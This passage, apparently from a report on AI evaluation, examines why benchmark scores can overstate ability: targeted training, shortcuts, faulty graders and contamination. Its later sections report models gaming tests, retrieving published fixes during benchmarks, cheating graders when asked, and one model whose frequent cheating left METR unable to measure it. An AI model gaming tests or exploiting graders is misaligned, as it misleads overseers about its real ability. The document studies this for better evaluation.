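On the other tests, 18 of the 28 changes are losses. The largest share of a gain that carried over is 23% (4.5 ÷ 19.2), for DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark) on repair. Repair looks like the test most similar to SWE-bench, yet six of the seven models got worse at it.

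Some of the losses have little to do with programming skill. The biggest falls came from SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, which sometimes ignored the instructions about how to answer. Without these two models, there are 9 gains and 11 losses, which is closer to no transfer than to general harm. Small changes are also uncertain, because each Django test has only 359 questions, which gives a score of 60% a standard error of about 2.6 points. Four of the seven models share one starting model, and if that model scored slightly low by chance on the generation test, all four would appear to have improved.

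A more serious limitation is that the models had learned to work as agents, searching through files and running commands over many steps, but Shibaev and colleagues tested them without tools and with a single attempt at each question. They did this to isolate how the training had affected the models' coding. But some of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench probably reflect better use of tools, which is useful well beyond SWE-bench and which the Django tests couldn't measure. The results are therefore good evidence that the training didn't improve the models' ability to write code in a single attempt, but weaker evidence that it taught them nothing they could use elsewhere.

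The Django code dates from April 2022, so the starting models had probably been trained on much of it and may have completed some methods from memory. Further training on other material could weaken that memory and lower the completion score, even if the model programmed as well as before.

In a second experiment, Shibaev and colleagues did the training themselves, which avoids the difference in tools. They trained separate copies of two of the starting models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on about 3,200 examples of generation, completion or repair. They kept related parts of Django together when dividing the code, so that no copy was trained on code closely related to a test question. All six copies improved on the task they were trained on, by between 5 and 23 points. On the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, 13 of the 18 scores fell. After training on completion, the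 larger model gained 14.5 points on that task but lost 22.8 on repair.

This is a clear case of over-optimisation by this section's standard, because a developer who reported only the practised task would have announced a large improvement in a model that had become worse at most of the other tasks. However, the training was deliberately narrow, and the researchers didn't try to find the best training method. Mixing the three tasks might have prevented much of the damage. Companies that build the largest models train them on far more varied material, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that gains across many benchmarks, including some outside programming, are stronger evidence of general improvement.

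### Familiar tasks with small changes

Outsiders rarely have a version of a large commercial model from before its targeted training, but they can alter a benchmark's tasks and see which models can still solve them. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match, and reported that many agents scored far lower on the altered tasks.

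*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison for two models, running the original and altered tasks in the same harness.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop | Altered score ÷ original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 82% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 81% |

The models attempted each original task four times and each altered task twice. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of each drop would be about 4 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain either drop. Qin and colleagues conclude that frontier models may overfit to specific benchmarks.

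The altered tasks may simply be harder, though. Suppose each change adds one requirement, and a model that would have solved the original task also meets the new requirement 82% of the time. DeepSeek's score would then fall from 75.8% to about 62%, and Kimi's from 83.8% to about 69%, very close to the actual results, even if neither model had been specially prepared for DeepSWE. The calculation is rough, because some changes replaced part of a task instead of adding to it, but it shows that a single drop is weak evidence of such preparation.

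Comparing models is more informative, because a harder test should lower every model's score, while targeted training should cause larger drops in the models that had more of it. In the replication, Kimi's score fell by 2.5 points more than DeepSeek's, with a standard error of about 6 points, so the comparison gives no evidence that one model had adapted to the original tasks more than the other. Either both had adapted to a similar degree, or the altered tasks are harder for all models.

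Models released before DeepSWE would make a useful comparison, since nobody could have trained them towards it. If they lost the same proportion of their scores, greater difficulty would be the better explanation. Benchmark authors could also write two versions of every task at the start and publish one of each pair at random. Neither set would then be harder on average, so a model that did much better on the published versions would have benefited from their publication. This comparison still wouldn't distinguish targeted training from leaked solutions, because a model that had memorised the original solution would also fail when the requirements changed.

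Drops can differ much more between models than these two did. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has a benchmark in which maintainers of open-source projects set the criteria for acceptable code. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a version with larger tasks and stricter grading. The new version's reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1.

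| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | New score ÷ old score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |

SWE-2 was less than 5 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the old version and more than 21 points behind on the new one. A uniform increase in difficulty would probably not widen the gap this much. We would expect roughly this pattern if SWE-2's developers had trained it on tasks like those in version 1.1.

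But we would also expect it if the leading models were better at long tasks, and version 1.1 had too few long tasks to show it. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, which only some models may have had all along. Cognition doesn't attribute the differences to benchmark-targeted training, and the scores can't show whether such training caused them, because the new tasks are harder in ways that only some developers may have prepared for. MaxxBench keeps most of each task the same, so unequal drops on it would be easier to interpret.

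### Sutskever's explanation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known argument that targeted training matters for the largest models. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he was puzzled that models did so well on difficult evaluations while their economic effect lagged behind. He gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first. When the user points this out, the model fixes the second bug and brings back the first.

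Sutskever suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused. He also said that somebody has to design the environments for this training, and a team that wants good results on release day will naturally ask what training would help with the evaluations. If models generalised well, this would do little harm, because practice for the tests would improve their other work too. But he thought that models generalise much worse than people do, and that this, combined with training aimed at the evaluations, could explain a lot of the gap between test scores and practical performance.

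Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thought current models are like the first student, but with even more practice.

The second experiment by Shibaev and colleagues fits both parts of this explanation on a small scale, because practice on one task produced large gains on that task and mostly losses on others. But it used only a few thousand examples of a single task at a time. A developer who builds environments for hundreds of different evaluations gives the model broad practice, even though each environment has a narrow purpose, and the model may have to learn general methods to do well on all of them. In the interview, Sutskever offered no measurements of how far this happens.

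The gap he described could also exist without targeted training. Benchmark tasks usually state what the program has to do, because a grader needs something definite to check, but users often leave things out. Cognition reports from its experience with Devin that models have trouble inferring what a user wants and respecting unstated constraints. A model that was never trained towards a benchmark could have the same trouble, and would then perform better in tests than in use.

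A developer could test Sutskever's explanation by training two copies of a model with the same amount of reinforcement learning. One copy would train in environments inspired by popular evaluations, and the other in environments drawn from users' requests. If the first copy scored higher on the evaluations but did no better on new user requests, his explanation would have direct support. If it did better on both, training towards the evaluations would have been a good way to teach the model.

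## Cues in a test that stand in for the skill

Even if no questions leaked and nobody aimed the training at the test, a model can get a high score without having the skill. Benchmark questions often contain shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in one set of questions but are not part of the skill. When the training data contains the same cue, a model can learn the cue instead of the skill, and an ordinary test won't show the difference. Researchers look for shortcuts by altering the questions so that the cue stops working. Scores often fall on the altered questions, but as with the altered coding tasks, the new versions may just be harder. Developers who know how the questions were altered can also prepare for those changes.

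### How a model learns a shortcut

Suppose that a developer wants a model to tell cows from camels in photographs. A shortcut can enter in three steps:

1. The developer collects equal numbers of photographs of each animal. In 90% of the cow photographs the background is grass, and in 90% of the camel photographs it is sand.
2. Training adjusts the model towards anything that reduces its errors. In 1,000 training photographs, the background alone gives the right answer for 900. Only the other 100 give the model a reason to learn what the animals look like.
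3. The developer tests the model on other photographs from the same collection, where the background is also right 90% of the time.

A model that uses only the background scores 90% on this test. On zoo photographs, where the background is unrelated to the animal, it scores 50%, the same as chance, because it never learned to recognise the animals. A second model that recognises 85% of the animals on any background would score 85% on both tests, but the benchmark would rank it below the background-only model. Adding more photographs from the same collection wouldn't correct the ranking, because their backgrounds follow the same pattern.

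*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) connects many separate failures of neural networks through the idea of shortcuts, which it describes as rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

Some of the best-known examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers wrote the second sentences for a large benchmark called SNLI, and their habits left cues to the answer, such as words like "nobody" in contradictions. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier given only the second sentence. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. This shows that cues were available, but not that models given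 both sentences relied on them.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models had learned to answer that one sentence implies another whenever the two share the same words. That rule often works, but "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". In their test, HANS, the first sentence always contains the words of the second but implies it only half the time. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, it nearly always answered that the first sentence implied the second, so it scored far below chance on the pairs where the first sentence didn't imply the second.

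When the researchers added similar pairs to the training data, models did much better on HANS. The models could apparently learn the distinction, but the original data had hardly required it. They may also have learned the sentence patterns in HANS.

### Equal scores from different solutions

Two models can get the same test score in different ways. In the animal example, one model might use only the background, while another recognises the animals but misidentifies those in the 10% of photographs that are blurred. Both score 90%. On zoo photographs with the same share of blurred images, the first would score 50% and the second 90%.

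In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification. They trained several copies of the same model, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the model's starting weights. The copies had nearly equal scores on the ordinary test but differed more under changed conditions. For example, copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

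A hospital with that camera therefore couldn't rely on the ordinary test to choose the best copy. Training on more data of the same kind might not help either, since all the copies already fit it about equally well. The hospital would need to test the copies on images from its own camera. Researchers who compare two designs under changed conditions also need several training runs of each, because a single run may be unusually good or bad.

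### VQA-CP and the reversed cue

If a test shares a cue with the training data, one remedy is to build a test where the cue fails. VQA-CP does this for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. In the datasets for this task, the first few words of a question often predict the answer. For example, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer yes. VQA-CP groups the questions of an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their opening words and splits them between training and test so that an answer common for a type in training is rare for that type in the test.

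Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that many methods did well by exploiting this reversal in answer frequencies. Suppose 90% of the answers to one type of question are yes in training but only 10% are in the test. A program can ignore the image and choose each answer with a probability inversely proportional to its frequency in training. The weights are 1/0.9 for yes and 1/0.1 for no, so it answers no 90% of the time. On the test it is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

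Teney and colleagues tried this kind of guessing and several other simple methods. The table shows their accuracy on yes-or-no questions, first on those held out from the training set and then on the official test.

| Method | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | 79% | 43% |
| Same model with its first choice ruled out | 44% | 82% |
| Guessing by training frequency | 70% | 26% |
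| Guessing by inverted frequency | 55% | 83% |

The best published method in the comparison scored 73% on the same test questions. Guessing by inverted frequency scored higher without using the image, but scored almost zero on questions with many possible answers, such as what a person is doing.

Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP had no separate validation set, so most researchers chose their models on the test set, which favoured any method that happened to reverse the training pattern. They also checked ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2, where yes and no are about equally common, so reversing their frequencies lowers the score only slightly. On VQA v2's yes-or-no questions, inverted guessing scored 64% and normal guessing scored 66%.

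Some of the progress may still have been real. Teney and colleagues also trained a model to avoid giving the correct answer when they paired a question with the wrong image. With a moderate setting, its overall score on the VQA-CP test rose by 12 points, but its score on questions whose answers are hard to guess rose by only 2. Its overall score on held-out training questions fell by more than 5 points.

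A known change to a test can become another target. If the developer in the animal example knows that the new test mostly shows cows on sand and camels on grass, they can reverse the background rule and score 90% again. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both the old and new kinds of data, since a model that reverses a cue can't do well on both. They also want future benchmarks to include several kinds of change, so that preparing for one is not enough.

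### New numbers in old mathematics questions

Researchers now apply the same idea to large language models by altering the questions in popular benchmarks. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the school mathematics test GSM8K into templates. They generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and a set called NoOp in which each question contains an irrelevant detail.

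| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate steps from their training data instead of reasoning. The versions with extra clauses are poor evidence for this because they are harder. For example, one question about the cost of a phone call gains a second price change and then a discount for large bills.

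Changing the names and numbers in a problem should make the test fairer, because the steps of the solution stay the same but any memorised wording or answer is less help. Changing only the names had little effect on scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the new versions than on the originals.

One objection is that many of these drops could be due to chance. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's 5.9-point drop is less than two standard errors. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov tested each model separately in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) and found that only three were significantly worse on the new versions and one was significantly better. When they tested groups of models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

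Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that most of the drops were significant, but their test treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact. They have since accepted that the results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, though they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their argument.

The critics' test for single models has a weakness too, because it ignores that each new question is a version of an old one. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, accounted for this when they re-ran 20 of the models. They found significant changes in 8, before correcting for the number of models tested. A non-significant result doesn't show that a model's score stayed the same, so a small general decline remains plausible.

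The new numbers also tend to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. In one template, the original question has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that using smaller numbers in this template would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the arithmetic correctly from 82.1% to 86.6%. This 4.5-point gain is close to the model's overall drop, but the same change would raise a Llama 3 model's chance by only 0.8 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the numbers were still within the range that models handle well.

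Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole set. After they allowed for this, 4 of the 8 significant changes were no longer significant. For one model, Phi-2, the drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. They concluded that reliance on learned patterns was the main remaining explanation for only two models. They tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

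### Details that don't matter

The drops on NoOp are far too large to be chance, and Ivanova and colleagues agree that they are significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The right answer is still the total number of kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama 3 model both subtracted the five small ones. Most school problems include only numbers the solution needs, so on an ordinary test the presence of a number is a good cue to use it. NoOp removes that cue without adding a step to the solution.

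However, people usually have a reason for mentioning a detail, so a solver might reasonably use it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with new questions, because the original NoOp set was never released. Claude Opus 4.6 added a detail to each question, and GPT-5.5 judged whether the detail was truly irrelevant, accepting only 117 of 945. On the full set, the drop in scores for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o resembled the original one. On the 117 accepted questions, these models lost at most 2 points, which was not significant.

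GPT-4o predates the original study, so its small loss can't be due to newer training. But the filter may have been too strict. It rejected the detail that bags "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season, which many readers would ignore in a question about the present. In the original study, o1-preview made a mistake of this kind when it applied last year's lower prices to a question about what a customer should pay now. The filter may therefore have removed some of the questions that best reveal the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, accepted 36% of the details, and the models showed no significant drop on those either. Human judgements of which details matter would settle more than comparing two AI judges that often disagreed.

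### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) made a much larger change in *EsoLang-Bench*. They wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models to solve them in obscure languages, most of which exist as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and a Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The models received the documentation for each language, and a solution had to pass all six tests for its problem.

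The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The table shows the highest score in each language across five ways of prompting, some of which let a model correct its program after seeing the errors.

| Language | GitHub projects with its tag | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
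| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

In the obscure languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter of the set. Adding three solved examples to the documentation raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to the models' lack of practice with these languages. The results show that skill in Python is not enough to program in every language from its documentation.

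But the languages are much harder to use. Sharma and Chopra describe the benchmark as hard "by construction", partly because the syntax is deliberately strange. Their figures also suggest that rarity isn't the whole explanation, since Befunge-98 has fewer tagged projects than Brainfuck or Whitespace but the highest score of the five. An experienced Python programmer would probably struggle with Whitespace too, so a score near zero is weak evidence that a model's ability in Python depends on shortcuts. A fairer comparison would use a new language that is as easy to learn as Python but has different commands.

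### Separating a cue from added difficulty

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changed 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. The original method still works on the simple versions, but a small change to the wording makes it fail on the hard versions. On the hard versions, o1-mini's score fell by about 16 points. The drop alone doesn't show that the model relied on a cue, because the new problems may need more difficult methods. Stronger evidence is that some models applied the original method to problems where it no longer worked.

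*ReverseMath* (2026) keeps the setting of a problem but asks for a different quantity. For example, "How many pens are in three boxes of four?" could become "How many boxes of four are needed for twelve pens?" This catches a model that remembers the original answer, though working backwards can be harder than solving the original. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes a model decode scrambled text before solving the problem, which adds a second task.

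Changing only the numbers in a problem avoids most of this extra difficulty if the new numbers are about the same size, but the choice of problems can still create a misleading drop in the score. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) alters problems that the tested model, or the model that supplied them, had already solved. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, whatever the numbers. Its score on the problems it solved is 100% by definition, but it would average 90% on new versions of them. This drop is another example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it would occur even if the model used no shortcut.

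*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies several kinds of change, at graded strengths, to the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic. Using several kinds makes it harder to prepare for all of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues had earlier found that such preparation can be narrow. After they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause, the model improved slightly on other questions of that type but did worse on questions with two added clauses.

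## Passing the grader without doing the task

A benchmark score also depends on how accurate the grader is. Graders make mistakes, and a system can learn to benefit from them. In 2026, auditors found serious faults in the tests behind two widely used coding benchmarks, and a program written to exploit such faults got full marks on six benchmarks without solving a single task. But faulty graders don't always inflate scores, because many reject correct work, and a model that passes by a trick could sometimes have solved the task anyway.

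### The arithmetic of an imperfect grader

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a system truly solves. Let FN be the share of correct answers that the grader rejects (false negatives), and FP the share of wrong answers that it accepts (false positives). Then

observed score = *p*(1 − FN) + (1 − *p*)FP.

Suppose a system solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the grader has FN = 0.10 and FP = 0.20. The grader accepts 45 of the 50 correct answers and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so the score is 55%. Now suppose the system learns what the grader fails to check, which raises FP to 0.60. The grader then accepts 30 wrong answers and the score rises to 75%, although the system still solves only 50 tasks. At the original error rates, the system would have had to solve about 79 tasks to score 75%.

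The grader is wrong about 15 of the 100 answers. The score of 55% is close to the truth only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

Progress looks smaller than it is when the error rates stay fixed, because each extra task solved adds only 1 − FN − FP to the count, or 0.7 in this example. It looks too large if, as the system develops, FP rises, as above, or FN falls because the system has learned arbitrary details that the grader requires. Cutting FN to zero would raise the score from 55% to 60% without any more tasks being solved.

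### OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified grades a code change with hidden tests, which come from the project's own fix for the problem. Some check that the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

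The audit, which OpenAI described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
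- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the tasks for their difficulty. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass any of them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only 3 points above the best result at the time. An audit of failures also reveals little about tests that are too lenient, because a lenient test makes a task look solved.

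OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the tasks before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that isn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns. Each reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task's text, for some tasks. This is good evidence of exposure, but OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so it doesn't show how many points the exposure added. In the formula's terms, exposure lowers FN, because it helps the model choose, from several correct solutions, one that the tests will accept.

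OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Pro has longer tasks, and OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of exposure in it. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

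Most of the faults again made correct solutions fail, because the tests were too strict or the descriptions were misleading or incomplete. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. By either count, about a quarter of the tasks had faults that penalise correct work. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so it must have passed some of those tasks too, whether by following the project's conventions, by guessing or from memory.

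### How many accepted solutions are wrong?

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines solutions that passed, looking for ones that should have failed. For each solution, an AI agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes new tests for those the solution may not meet. It keeps only tests that the benchmark's reference solution passes. If the solution fails one of these tests, a second agent checks whether the description requires the tested behaviour.

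The method rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions, or 34.4%. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Share rejected | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

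The figure for DeepSWE is surprising, because Datacurve wrote the benchmark's tests from scratch to avoid the faults of SWE-bench. Datacurve had checked the tests on a sample of 30 tasks, with a language model as judge, and VentureBeat reported that they wrongly accepted a solution only 0.3% of the time. A separate study, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), found 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 that had passed DeepSWE, or 0.9%.

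The gap between 0.9% and 43.5% probably depends largely on what counts as wrong. Yao and colleagues search for any input on which a solution breaks a requirement. In one of their examples, a solution handles list reversal correctly unless the program copies the list's elements back into the same list. A reviewer might reasonably call that solution correct, and many users would never notice the fault. The solution in another example is clearly wrong, because the model cut the end off a compressed file to pass a size test, which left the file unreadable.

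The length of the tasks also affects the rejection rate. If a model meets each requirement 97% of the time, it misses at least one in 14% of its solutions when there are 5 requirements, and in 46% when there are 20. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro, so a high rejection rate doesn't imply that the models were gaming the tests.

The corrected success rates may also be too low, because Yao and colleagues re-examined only the passes. If the tests also reject correct solutions, as OpenAI found on SWE-bench Pro, some of the failures should count as successes. In Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a model judged that the benchmark rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. VentureBeat gives the total error rate as 32%, about the sum of the two, so both figures appear to be shares of all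 attempts. If so, the benchmark understated the average success rate in the sample by about 15 points. This evidence is limited, since it relies on a model's judgements and Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark.

Lenient tests do further harm when developers use them to choose training data, because wrong solutions that pass the tests become training examples. Rajan examined 873 of the passing solutions used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, one of the coding models whose scores on other tasks fell in the study by Shibaev and colleagues. On a case described in the task, 19.4% of these solutions behaved differently from the reference solution. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong and most of the other differences to be harmless.

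### Programs that work only on the visible cases

If a system can see some of the grader's cases, it may produce something that works on little else. In the extreme case, a program could store the answers to the visible cases and return them. *CAE-Bench* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with engineering software. An AI agent writes a program that must solve one kind of physical problem, such as the flow of a liquid, for many shapes, materials and starting conditions. The agent sees the inputs of the public cases but not their correct outputs. The evaluators then run the program on both the public cases and held-out cases.

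OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.21 out of 100 on the public test cases and 42.00 on the held-out ones. On the 22 tasks where it had a perfect public score, it averaged 66.97 on the held-out cases. All 12 models did worse on held-out cases, so the public scores overstated how well their programs worked.

The held-out scores may be lower for reasons other than overfitting. Zhou and colleagues caution that the held-out cases cover different physical conditions, which may have lowered the scores. The regressional variant of Goodhart's law could also explain a drop, because there are only 46 public cases for the 56 tasks with varying inputs, so a perfect public score usually means passing a single case. A program that handles 67% of possible inputs has a 67% chance of passing one typical case, and if it passes, its score will appear to fall from 100 to 67 on the rest.

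Passing the public cases still predicted a higher held-out score. If each public case belongs to a different task, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 67 on the held-out cases of tasks where it had a perfect public score, and only about 19 on those of the other tasks.

### High scores without solving the tasks

A team at Berkeley built a program that solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks for AI agents, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last, as Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an automated audit of ten agent benchmarks, found that in nine of them, more than 90% of the tasks could be exploited because of faults in the overall design rather than in individual tasks.

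These results show what a deliberate attack can achieve, but not how much of any published score comes from exploiting the grader. The same is true of an audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), which asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks without seeing the graders. The models succeeded on 22% of the tasks overall and on 53% of those in the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0.

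The rate of successful cheating also depends on the model. Rajan asked two versions of Claude to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing solution that behaved differently from the reference on 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. Not every difference is an error, but the rates were still 8% and 22% when only differences on cases that the task describes were counted. On both measures, the stronger model found more gaps in the same tests, so FP can rise as models improve even if nobody changes the grader.

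Models can also take shortcuts without being asked. Researchers call this reward hacking when the shortcut earns a high score but defeats the purpose of the task. When a benchmark uses old bugs whose fixes are public, an agent may be able to find the answer during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared scores with and without access to these fixes. The article appeared on the website of Cursor, which sells coding tools and makes one of the tested models, Composer 2.5. The table gives results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

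| Model | Usual conditions | Without access to published fixes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

When models can't access the fixes, the order of the bottom three reverses. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 shrinks from 14.8 points to 6.0, so only 40% of the gain carries over to the stricter test.

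Under stricter conditions that blocked most of the internet, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its original successes. The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its score, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer look them up, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without them. Marking every retrieved answer wrong would therefore understate its ability, just as marking every leaked question wrong did for ERNIE. Some of the 14-point drop may also reflect the loss of legitimate help from the internet.

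### One model with three time horizons

When a model cheats, the evaluator has to decide how to count the attempt. This decision had an extreme effect when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

In METR (2026), cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating among the public models that METR had tested in its standard harness. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

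| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, for the same model on the same tasks. The rule also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

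All three rules have drawbacks. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Any cheating METR failed to detect would count as success under every rule.

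METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing systems. This supports a figure closer to 11 hours than to 270, though some of those benchmark results came from OpenAI. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between models could come from the test conditions.

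### What better grading costs

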